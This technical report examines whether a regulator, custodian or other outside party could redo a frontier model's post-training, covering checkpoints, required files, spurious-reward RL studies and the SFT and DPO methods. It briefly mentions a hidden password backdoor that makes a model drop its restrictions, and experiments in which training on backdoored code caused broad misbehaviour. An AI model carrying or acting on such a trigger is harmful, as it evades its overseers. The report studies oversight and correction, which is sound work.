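# Redoing a frontier model's post-training: what it would cost an outside party, and whether it could be done

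## What post-training does and what an outsider would have to redo

Developers build a language model in two broad steps. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces base weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word the model is likely to write next. Post-training then adjusts those numbers to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions, works through problems, uses tools and declines some requests. Developers normally do both steps themselves, but a regulator, a court-appointed custodian, a company that buys a failed developer's assets or a public laboratory might one day hold the base weights and have to do the second step alone.

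Whether an outside party could redo post-training bears on a dispute about who should correct an AI model that behaves badly. One practical argument for giving the developer the final say is that correcting a model means training it again. That takes the weights, many specialised processors, and a pipeline of data, software and scoring programs that a large staff has tuned over years, and only the developer has all of these. On this view, an outside party without them would probably produce a weaker model and perhaps a less safe one, and handing over the weights would create a second place somebody could steal them from.

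Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves a final say for itself, but the reasons given for this don't require it to be the only party able to retrain Claude. Claude's "constitution" describes the values Anthropic trains Claude towards. Its primary author, Amanda Askell, says on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic's guidelines outrank a business customer's instructions because the company is "ultimately kind of responsible for Claude" (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). She adds that models should not undermine human efforts to oversee and retrain them, because people need a backstop at this stage of AI development. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, made a similar point in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself. He also separated the power to correct a model from the power to instruct it, just as the person who can fire an employee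 need not be the person who gives the orders. Another party could provide the backstop if it were able to oversee and retrain Claude.

Critics of the arrangement have mostly argued about who has the authority to choose a model's values. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that a team in San Francisco chose, without democratic authorisation, the values of a model that people use in dozens of countries. One remedy he raises is a requirement that developers train frontier models on publicly chosen principles. If a developer refused, someone else would have to be able to do the training.

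In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Lawfare pointed out that the government might go further and demand that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. Even that demand would have left the retraining to Anthropic. The company had the means to train a different Claude, but it had little technical control over the copies it had already supplied. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

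The premise at issue is therefore the narrow factual claim that only the developer could run the post-training pipeline. People who disagree about who should be in charge can still examine it together.

### One prompt through the stages

Suppose a user types: "I have £12,000 in an account that pays 3.5% a year. What will it be worth in ten years, and should I leave it there?" The first question has a checkable answer, £16,927 with yearly compounding, while the second is a matter of judgment. The replies described below are illustrations, not recorded outputs.

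**Base weights.** A base model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a string of text. Software draws one token, adds it to the string and repeats. This procedure continues a question the same way it continues any other text, so the result may not be an answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that language models can continue any text, but that OpenAI has fine-tuned its own on conversations in which they play one participant, the assistant. Given the savings question, a base model might write three more questions in the style of a finance forum, an argument between two people replying to it, or the rest of a textbook exercise.

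The right sum may well appear in some of these continuations, because the pretraining text contains plenty of examples of compound interest. A suitable prompt layout makes this more likely. In Carlsmith's example, a prompt asks about British policy and ends with Tony Blair's name and a colon, and the model continues with what Blair would plausibly say. Formatting a savings question as a financial adviser's column would produce better advice in the same way. Many recent base models are also closer to an assistant than this description suggests, because developers often add worked solutions and instructions in mid-training, a late stage of base training on selected data.

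**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, also called instruction tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts. As in pretraining, the training program raises the probability of each next token in the example, but it counts only the assistant's side of the conversation. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of examples put together at Amazon in which 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens counted towards training. The rest (user messages, system messages and the results of tool calls) served as context. After SFT, the model answers the savings question in the expected form, with a short calculation, a figure and some advice, and then stops. The calculation can still be wrong. For example, the model might add 3.5% of the original £12,000 ten times and arrive at £16,200.

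**Preference tuning.** This stage uses preference data, which are pairs of answers to one prompt with one marked as better. For example, two replies might both reach £16,927, but one tells the user to move the money at once, while the other mentions inflation and asks whether the user will need the money soon. No program can settle which is better, but a person or another model can choose between them. Developers can use these choices in two ways. They can train a reward model, which learns from many such pairs to score answers, and then train the assistant towards high scores. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Preference tuning affects more than the manner of the answers. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert,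 who built post-training recipes at the Allen Institute for AI, remarks that it also makes models better at mathematics and code.

**Reinforcement learning (RL)** trains the model without example answers. The model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the choices behind the high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader may be a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a program that checks whether the answer is right. For the savings question, it would compare the final figure with 16,927, so only attempts that compound the interest would earn the reward. Over many problems, the model learns to write out and check its steps, because attempts that do so succeed more often. Such a grader provides no signal about the advice in the second half of the reply. Tasks that involve tools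 also need an RL environment, a simulated setting with files and software in which the model can act.

Anyone can compare these stages by running the same prompt on published checkpoints. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used three model families whose makers have released a checkpoint for every stage from base to RL. Two are built on Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and one on OLMo 2, at 13 billion. When a company offers a model only through a paid interface, the base version is not available, so an outsider cannot tell which habits came from post-training and which the model already had.

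Chang and colleagues post-trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in eight consecutive stages and measured the results stage by stage. After SFT alone, their model scored 90.8% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, compared with 84.2% for Z.ai's own finished version. RL on reasoning problems then raised its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 68.2% to 73.5%, while its AIME score fell to 88.0%. RL on instruction-following raised its score on one test of that skill from 63.8% to 77.8%. A last stage based on preferences raised its win rate in creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%.

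The figure after SFT makes imitation look stronger than it is, because part of what SFT passed on came from reinforcement learning that other laboratories had already paid for. The team took all its examples from 17 public datasets, and several of these contain reasoning written by finished models such as DeepSeek-R1.

### How published recipes changed

Developers have rearranged these stages several times. The table follows the history in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), and its last column adds what someone would need to repeat each recipe.

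| Year | Recipe | Order of training | What a repeat requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | SFT, then a reward model, then RL against it | Human-written answers and human comparisons |
| 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | A reward model picks the best of several answers, then SFT, then DPO; six rounds | Comparisons, a reward model, fresh answers in every round |
| 2024 | Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Selected prompts, preference pairs, checkable problems |
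| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Short SFT, reasoning RL, SFT on the model's own best answers, more RL | A small set of long worked solutions, checkable problems in bulk, much more computing for RL |
| 2026 | MiMo Flash V2, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra | A specialist model for each domain, then one model trained to match them all | Data, tasks and graders for about six to more than ten specialists |

Post-training still follows the same basic order, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as imitation to establish form followed by reinforcement to push judgment. It notes that frontier laboratories repeat this sequence more than once. The difficulty for an outsider has changed. In 2022 the scarce ingredient was human labelling, which anyone with a budget could commission. By 2025 it was checkable tasks and the computing power to attempt them on a large scale. The 2026 recipes are also harder to organise.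 *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, each with its own SFT and RL, and a large company can give each one to a different team. Lambert says in the Interconnects discussion that even the simpler recipe for OLMo 3, a 2025 model, was close to the limit of what the Allen Institute could organise.

An outsider need not copy the newest pattern. Lambert and Timbers list several strong 2026 models that don't merge specialists this way, including Kimi K2.5 and MAI-Thinking-1, and Amazon ran its eight stages one after another. A more serious limit of the table is that its entries since 2024 come from developers that release their weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish far less about how they post-train their leading models, so a custodian holding one of those companies' base weights could have to redo more steps than any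 row in the table lists.

### Four levels of success

Whether an outsider "could redo" post-training depends on what counts as having done it. Four levels, measured against the developer's own finished model, keep the possible answers apart:

1. **A usable assistant.** The model holds a conversation, follows ordinary instructions, stops when it has finished and declines plainly dangerous requests. It may be much weaker than the original.
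2. **The original's ability in one domain.** The model matches the original in, say, mathematics or coding, whatever happens elsewhere.
3. **The original's ability across the board.** One model matches the original in reasoning, coding, tool use, search, writing and long conversations.
4. **The original's behaviour with one chosen fault corrected.** Users and safety testers find the model they know, including its refusals, its tone and habits that no benchmark covers, with one specified fault gone.

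The first three levels concern how able the model is. Level 4 concerns whether it is still the same model, which is what a regulator would normally mean by a correction, and high scores do not establish that. Amazon's model beat Z.ai's finished version on every benchmark Amazon reported except creative writing, where it won 53.0% of comparisons and Z.ai's won 60.3%. On those tests it comes close to level 3, helped by public data that appeared after Z.ai's release. But Amazon was not trying to reproduce the original's behaviour, and its model is plainly different as well as better. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 76.9%, while Z.ai's version scored 33.6%.

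For Claude, level 4 would be even harder to reach from published material. Carlsmith pointed out that the constitution is public, but the training data and some of the techniques are not. The constitution also leaves much to the model's judgment, so two teams could follow it faithfully and still train models that treat the same borderline request differently.

### Rebuilding a model and changing a finished one

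A developer that finds a fault can train the finished model a little further on examples aimed at the fault, or change one ingredient of its recipe and rerun the rest. It rarely starts over from the base weights with nothing else. Lambert describes changing the recipe as ordinary practice, in which teams adjust each part of a recipe that stays fairly stable but is "hard to rebuild from scratch". An outsider without the recipe cannot rerun it, but can train the model further if it has the finished weights. It then starts with the original's abilities and only has to fix the fault. If it started from the base weights, it would begin below level 1 and have to restore every refusal, tool format and habit of tone.

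Further training can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. Carlsmith cites experiments in which a model trained on code with malicious backdoors went on to behave badly in many unrelated ways. The favoured explanation is that training on such code pushes the model towards the kind of character who would write it, but he stresses that the evidence is early and far from rigorous. Ordinary training can do milder damage. Every later stage of Amazon's pipeline updated the same parameters as the earlier ones, and the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell from 67.8% after the coding-agent stage to 65.6% in the finished model, though the drop may be partly noise. Anyone who makes even a small correction therefore has to test the whole model again, not only the part they meant to change.

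Starting again from the base weights makes most sense when nobody can find the fault. Carlsmith's example is a hidden password that makes a model drop its restrictions for whoever knows it; he said that current arrangements are not in a great position to rule this out. Further training on the finished weights might leave such a mechanism in place. Redoing post-training from the base weights would discard everything the developer's post-training had added, but it would keep anything planted during pretraining or mid-training.

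## Checking the starting weights

An outside party would first have to find out which point in training the weights came from, because the amount of work left depends on it. Developers use the word "base" for checkpoints from quite different points in training.

### Kinds of checkpoint

The files might hold a raw checkpoint from the end of pretraining, one that has also been through mid-training, or a finished assistant.

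Mid-training now includes a good deal of what used to be post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the weights and data for every stage. After more than five trillion tokens of pretraining, the institute trained Olmo 3 on a mix of 100 billion tokens. About 8% of the mix was step-by-step reasoning written by other models, among them GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and about 6% was instructions with answers, some of them from the SFT set for Tülu 3. The institute still calls the resulting weights Olmo 3 Base, although the reasoning and instruction data together came to some 14 billion tokens, about a third of the size of Amazon's entire SFT set for GLM-4.5-Air.

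The institute included this material to prepare the model for post-training. A comparison run without it, using the same total number of tokens, averaged 48.8 instead of 50.7 on tests for base models and scored 43.1 instead of 48.7 in mathematics. Mid-training as a whole has a much larger effect. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 12.7 on the institute's mathematics tests after four trillion tokens of pretraining, and 40.4 after another 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

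A checkpoint's current scores are a poor guide to how it will respond to further training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, gave the same reinforcement learning (RL), with correct grading, to two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. One reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Accuracy at predicting held-out code may be a better guide. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it trained a smaller Qwen model on three amounts of code, then gave each version the same SFT and RL. The versions that predicted held-out code more accurately earned more reward in RL. Cursor tested only three versions of one model, so a short trial run of RL would still be the safer test.

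If the files hold a raw checkpoint, the outsider has to do the mid-training too. The computing is fairly cheap. Mid-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about a day and a half on 1,024 H100 processors. That is roughly 37,000 GPU-hours, or about $74,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Choosing the data took far more work. The institute tried 25 sources in 80 short training runs for mathematics alone, then tested the full mix in five rounds. An outsider could save most of that effort by reusing the published mix.

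Someone who has only the finished weights can't subtract the post-training, so they can only train on top of it. This can work well for ability and style. The Allen Institute built Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives short answers, on top of a version that wrote long reasoning first. Its scores improved, and the answers stayed short with no leftover reasoning. Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 the "base model" for its own coding model, although Moonshot AI released K2.5 as a conversational model. But there may be less left to gain. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same RL to the base and finished versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the finished version improved only marginally compared with the base version.

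The holder can partly test which kind of checkpoint it has. Chat systems mark the start and end of each turn with special tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues found that a model trained on these tokens in mid-training produces them in reply to ordinary prompts. If a supposed base model does this, it was probably trained on chat data. Even without them, it may have been trained on plenty of chat data, because developers can remove the markers first, as the institute did when it separated the turns in its own instruction data with blank lines instead. To be sure, the holder needs the developer's records of what went into mid-training.

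### What has to come with the weights

Running or training a set of weights requires several other items. Most of these take up little space, but an order to hand over "the weights" might not cover them.

The **tokenizer** splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, which selects a row in the model's first table of weights. The wrong tokenizer would select the wrong rows and make the output nonsense, so the holder would notice at once.

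Mistakes in the **chat format** are easier to miss. When Ettinger and colleagues mid-trained a model on conversations with special turn markers, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same layout in ordinary text, it scored 46.02. The score fell to 0 mainly because the scoring program could no longer pick out the answers among the stray markers. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the mathematics scores of its base models, which had never been trained on that template. An outside party that tests base weights in the wrong format will underrate them, and may later mistake the recovery for a benefit of its own training.

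The **architecture code** specifies how the tables of weights fit together. Standard software is enough for some models, but on its download pages for Kimi K2.5 and the newer Kimi K3, Moonshot AI tells users to run custom code that comes with the model. Without that code, engineers would have to work out the design from the shapes of the tables and whatever the developer had published.

**Numerical precision** is the number of bits that store each value. Developers often distribute weights in a compressed form that suits running a model better than training it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* notes, for example, describe storing the model's checkpoints in an 8-bit format. Small numerical details can ruin a training run. Cursor's RL diverged when a 4-bit format used one scaling factor for a whole table of values, and Cursor fixed this by giving each token its own factor. A faster, approximate form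 of division also made 4-bit training diverge, but only after about a hundred steps, and it did no harm in an 8-bit format.

**Long-context settings** determine how the model tracks position in a long text. To extend Olmo 3 from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, the Allen Institute rescaled the position signals only in the layers that attend to the whole text, not in those that attend to a nearby window. This worked best of the variants it tried. A holder who didn't know about the setting could end up with a model that handles short prompts normally but does badly on long documents. The base weights might also lack long-context ability altogether, because developers add it at different stages. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Llama 3.1's developers extended the context before mid-training, Qwen's after mid-training, and GLM-4.5's after SFT. Developers have used anything from under 20 billion tokens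 to 840 billion for this step.

**Expert routing** matters in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Reinforcement learning usually runs the model in two programs, one to generate attempts and another to update the weights. Cursor found that tiny numerical differences could make the two programs send the same token to different experts. The update then uses the wrong probabilities, which adds noise to training. To fix this, Cursor recorded the experts used during generation and made the training program use the same ones, except where its own router rated a choice as implausible.

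### Why a recipe can mislead on another base

An outsider that borrows a published recipe can't assume it will work on different weights. Much of the research on RL for mathematics used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and experiments since 2025 suggest that some of the gains came more from those models than from the methods.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, an RL method that compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for several attempts at the same problem. They then replaced the correct grader with worse ones, including one that gave rewards at random. The table shows the gains they reported on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

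| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random attempts | 21.4 |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

The same rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

Shao and colleagues attribute the higher scores from random rewards to a limit in GRPO, which caps a token's new probability in each update at (1 + ε) times its old one. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. They argue that, over many random updates, this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. For example, Qwen often writes its reasoning as program code without running it, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. If such a habit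 helps solve the problems, scores improve even though the rewards carry no information.

Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. The researchers then repeated the RL on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, proposing that the false rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

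Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the original experiment, reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including this one, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

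Contamination does not explain everything, though. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and calculated that the effect of the cap is too weak to teach a model anything. They think the model's strength matters more, because a random grader has fewer wrong answers to reward when the model is usually right. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards brought no consistent gain and sometimes did harm. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), false rewards helped Llama on only two kinds of logic task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and treats it as open, because the studies differ in prompts, settings and models. It also reports that the original gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

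Mao and colleagues' reply links the puzzle to mid-training. They trained OLMo-2 checkpoints with random rewards on synthetic problems, where memorised answers could not help, and saw large gains only in checkpoints from after mid-training had begun. In one experiment, they trained two checkpoints, one from just before mid-training started and one from just after, on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had produced the attempts, it improved by 0.6 points on average and the later one by 4.5. The headline figures come from lucky runs, such as the best of 16, which took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%.

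In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a mid-trained checkpoint's score on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never rose above 23%. This training could not have taught the model any mathematics, so it must have brought out an ability the model had already gained in mid-training.

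Contamination probably explains much of the original MATH-500 result, but Mao and colleagues' experiments show that gains can also have other causes. Whatever the cause, an outsider may not get the same gain from a different base. A recipe that adds 20 points to one base may depend on memorised answers, a habit of writing code, or worked solutions from mid-training, and another base may have none of these.

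An outsider can guard against this fairly cheaply. It can try several prompt formats before training to get a fair starting score, and test on problems written after the weights were finished. It can also repeat a trial run with random rewards, as Ettinger and colleagues did with Olmo 3. The model's scores stayed flat or fell, which they took as evidence that they had removed test problems from the training data. The OLMo-2 results make that inference less certain, but comparing the two runs still shows whether a gain depends on the grader. The outsider also needs to search again for settings such as the learning rate on each base model.

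### Who publishes base weights, and on what terms

Developers differ in whether they release base weights, and often the same developer releases them for some models but not others. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates the release of base and finished weights separately, lists open models such as Olmo 3, SmolLM3 and the Swiss Apertus. Alibaba released a base version of Qwen 3 8B but, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, not of Qwen 3 32B. It also had not released the base version of the much larger Qwen3-235B when Moonshot AI wanted to compare it with Kimi K2 in 2025, so Moonshot used an older Qwen model instead.

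DeepSeek has published base weights for V3, Moonshot for Kimi K2, Z.ai for GLM-4.5-Air and NVIDIA for Nemotron Nano 9B. OpenAI has released only the post-trained weights of its gpt-oss models.

The supply of open weights could shrink. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* reports that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. But it also reports that Meta, long the best-known publisher of open weights, released its first closed model in April 2026. According to *Kimi's Tightrope*, Alibaba has experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud service.

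Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish neither the base nor the finished weights of their strongest models. We therefore assume that an outsider has the base weights of such a model. To get them, the outsider would have to buy them, obtain a court order or secure the developer's cooperation.

When developers do publish weights, they often use a permissive licence. Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss use the Apache 2.0 licence and GLM-5 uses the MIT licence, which both allow commercial use and modification. Kimi K2.5 adds a condition to the MIT licence. According to the text a commenter copied into the Hacker News thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". The condition also covers derivative works, so retraining the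 model does not remove it. Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Moonshot called this arrangement an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

Moonshot tightened its terms with Kimi K3 in July 2026. A company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A regulator or public laboratory that retrained K3 for its own tests would fall outside that clause, but a large cloud company that hosted the retrained model for paying customers would probably need Moonshot's consent. A closed model has no public licence, so the order or contract that transfers the weights would also have to grant the right to modify them and to let other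 people use the result.

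## Instruction examples, preference data and reward models

Once an outside party has the base weights and the right to modify them, it needs examples of good answers and a way to tell better answers from worse ones, neither of which the weights contain. The Allen Institute published both kinds of data for Olmo 3, which shows how much an outsider can now get without the original developer's help.

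### The supervised stage in Olmo 3

The SFT set for Olmo 3 Think, the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons at length, has 2.25 million examples. The institute gathered the prompts from public datasets and its own earlier projects, and other companies' models wrote nearly all the answers. The table groups the counts that Ettinger and colleagues give for each source.

| Kind of prompt | Examples | Who wrote the answers |
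|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 957,000 | Mostly QwQ-32B |
| Coding | 669,000 | Mostly QwQ-32B |
| Precise instructions | 356,000 | QwQ-32B |
| Languages other than English | 97,000 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Safety | 86,000 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Everyday chat | 83,000 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Tables, and questions about the model itself | 5,000 | Mostly DeepSeek-R1 |

The set has less variety than its size suggests. Most of the mathematics comes from OpenThoughts3, a public dataset that pairs each problem with 16 different solutions, so the 753,000 mathematics examples cover only about 47,000 problems. Some of the original solutions broke off before reaching an answer. The institute had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, write those again with the limit doubled to 32,000 tokens, and discarded any that still didn't finish. Most of the chat prompts come from WildChat, a public collection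 of real conversations with chatbots.

The institute used programs to check some of the answers. GPT-4.1 wrote test cases for many of the coding problems, and the institute dropped solutions that failed them. For precise instructions, such as a word limit, a program checked each condition. Other filters removed runaway repetition, material with unclear licences, and requests the model could never fulfil, such as drawing a picture. To remove traces of the models that had written the answers, the institute deleted replies that mentioned other developers or another model's cutoff date, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. It also removed training data that shared at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences.

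To choose the proportions, the institute started from 100,000 reasoning examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and trained a separate model on each combination. Adding examples of precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, a test of obeying checkable instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4, but a coding score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding chat examples raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a model judges the quality of replies, from 19.0 to 38.5. Nearly every category helped on some test, so the final mix has some of each. These trials used an OLMo 2 checkpoint, so an outsider with a very different base model would probably want to repeat a few.

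During SFT, the training program minimises this loss for each example:

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the example answer, and π is the probability the model gives that token after the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. A token given a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the loss, and one given 0.5 adds 0.69. The formula has no term for whether the answer is right, so training pushes the model toward a wrong solution in the data as strongly as toward a correct one. This is why the institute put so much work into filtering.

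This stage took a modest amount of computing, about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at $2 an hour. The institute tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 H100 GPUs for 36 hours, and averaged the weights from two of the runs.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Olmo 3's base model scored 43.8 and the model after SFT scored 95.6, but the test conditions differed. The base model was given four worked examples and could write at most 1,024 tokens, while the SFT model was given none and could write 32,768. Some of the gain therefore comes from the extra room to reason, and some of the ability came earlier, from the worked solutions in mid-training.

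### How DPO learns from a pair

SFT shows the model what to write but never what to avoid. Preference tuning adds that second kind of information. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the simplest common method, which minimises this loss for each pair of answers:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

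The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.
- π is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer.
- π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it, usually the model as it stood after SFT.
- β is a setting that controls how closely the model stays to the reference.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

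Take the two replies to the savings question again, with the one that mentions inflation preferred to the one that tells the user to move the money at once. Suppose the log-probabilities are as follows:

| | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −120 | −100 |
| Model after some training | −115 | −110 |
| Change | +5 | −10 |

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both log ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the log ratios are 5 and −10. With β at 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1.5, and the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. This pair now has much less influence on the weights, because DPO scales each update by how wrongly the model still ranks the pair, and that factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18.

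The preferred reply is still less probable than the rejected one, with a log-probability of −115 against −110. DPO measures only how far each reply's probability has moved from the reference model's. The loss would therefore fall even if both replies became less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability fell further, and this can do real damage.

The formula comes from an older problem, finding the model that maximizes reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the reference model. The solution gives each answer the probability π = π_ref × exp(r/β) / Z, where r is the answer's reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The difference is the expression inside σ, so DPO can use the model's own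 probabilities where older methods needed a separate model to supply r.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, where it matched or beat reinforcement learning at summarising text and in single-turn dialogue. Developers have since used it to train much larger models. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute divided each log ratio by the answer's length in tokens, so that length alone would not make an answer count for more, and set β to 5. If the two savings replies were 60 and 50 tokens long, the number inside σ would be 5 × (5/60 + 10/50), or about 1.42, which is close to the earlier 1.5.

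### What a reward model adds

A reward model learns from the same pairs, with a loss of the same shape:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The scores r come from a separate network, often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. If this network gives the two savings replies 2.1 and 0.6, the gap is 1.5 and the loss is again 0.20. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the loss, so the scores rank answers to the same prompt but don't measure quality on a fixed scale.

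A separate reward model is worth training because it can score answers that nobody has compared. Meta used one for rejection sampling in Llama 3. The model wrote several answers per prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta kept only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt for the next round of SFT.

The other main use of a reward model is as the target for reinforcement learning. For each answer y to a prompt x, the model being trained receives a reward of r(x, y) − β [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]. The subtracted term keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained to score, because the scores become unreliable further away. Even so, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that training a reliable reward model is hard and that a poor one can greatly affect the result.

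A custodian should also ask for the reward models by name, because they are separate files. To train a new reward model, the custodian would need comparisons, preferably between answers written by its own SFT model, because another model's answers may differ from those the reward model will score. DPO has the same mismatch when its preference pairs come from another model. Rafailov and colleagues reduce it by first fine-tuning on the preferred answers and using the resulting model as the reference.

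The Allen Institute did not use a trained reward model. It used DPO for preference tuning, and in the RL stage it had Qwen3 32B, a general-purpose model, score open-ended chat replies from 0 to 1.

### Delta learning

A person or a model usually still has to judge which answer in a pair is better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by taking the preferred answer from one model and the rejected answer from a smaller model in the same family, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. Training on these pairs improved a third model even when neither of the first two was stronger than it.

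In a toy experiment, Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per reply. SFT on replies with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs where the preferred reply had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs where both replies had three headings barely changed it. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the replies, far past the examples themselves. This is useful if the difference is quality, but the same thing will happen with any accidental difference between the preferred and rejected replies.

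Geng and colleagues then tried the method on the preference stage of Tülu 3. The original recipe used 271,000 prompts, answers from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scoring that cost about $10,000. They kept the prompts but paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and treated the 3B model's answer as the better one instead of scoring them. Training on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored only 57.5. When GPT-4o judged the new pairs, it preferred the 3B model's answer 80.5% of the time.

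They also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, which can be treated as a direction in space. Its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Suppose two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with the correct direction. Moving a student towards the first and away from the second pushes it by 0.2 along the correct direction, plus some error. In a space with many dimensions, that error rarely lines up with the student's own mistakes, so the student usually improves. The proof doesn't cover language models, but it suggests why the experimental result might hold.

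A gap between the preferred and rejected answers does not always help. The 8B model got worse when it was trained to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over answers from one with 32 or 14 billion. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, which the DPO loss allows. The researchers suspect that both answers were much better than anything the 8B model could write, and that lowering the probability of the rejected one therefore suppressed good behaviour.

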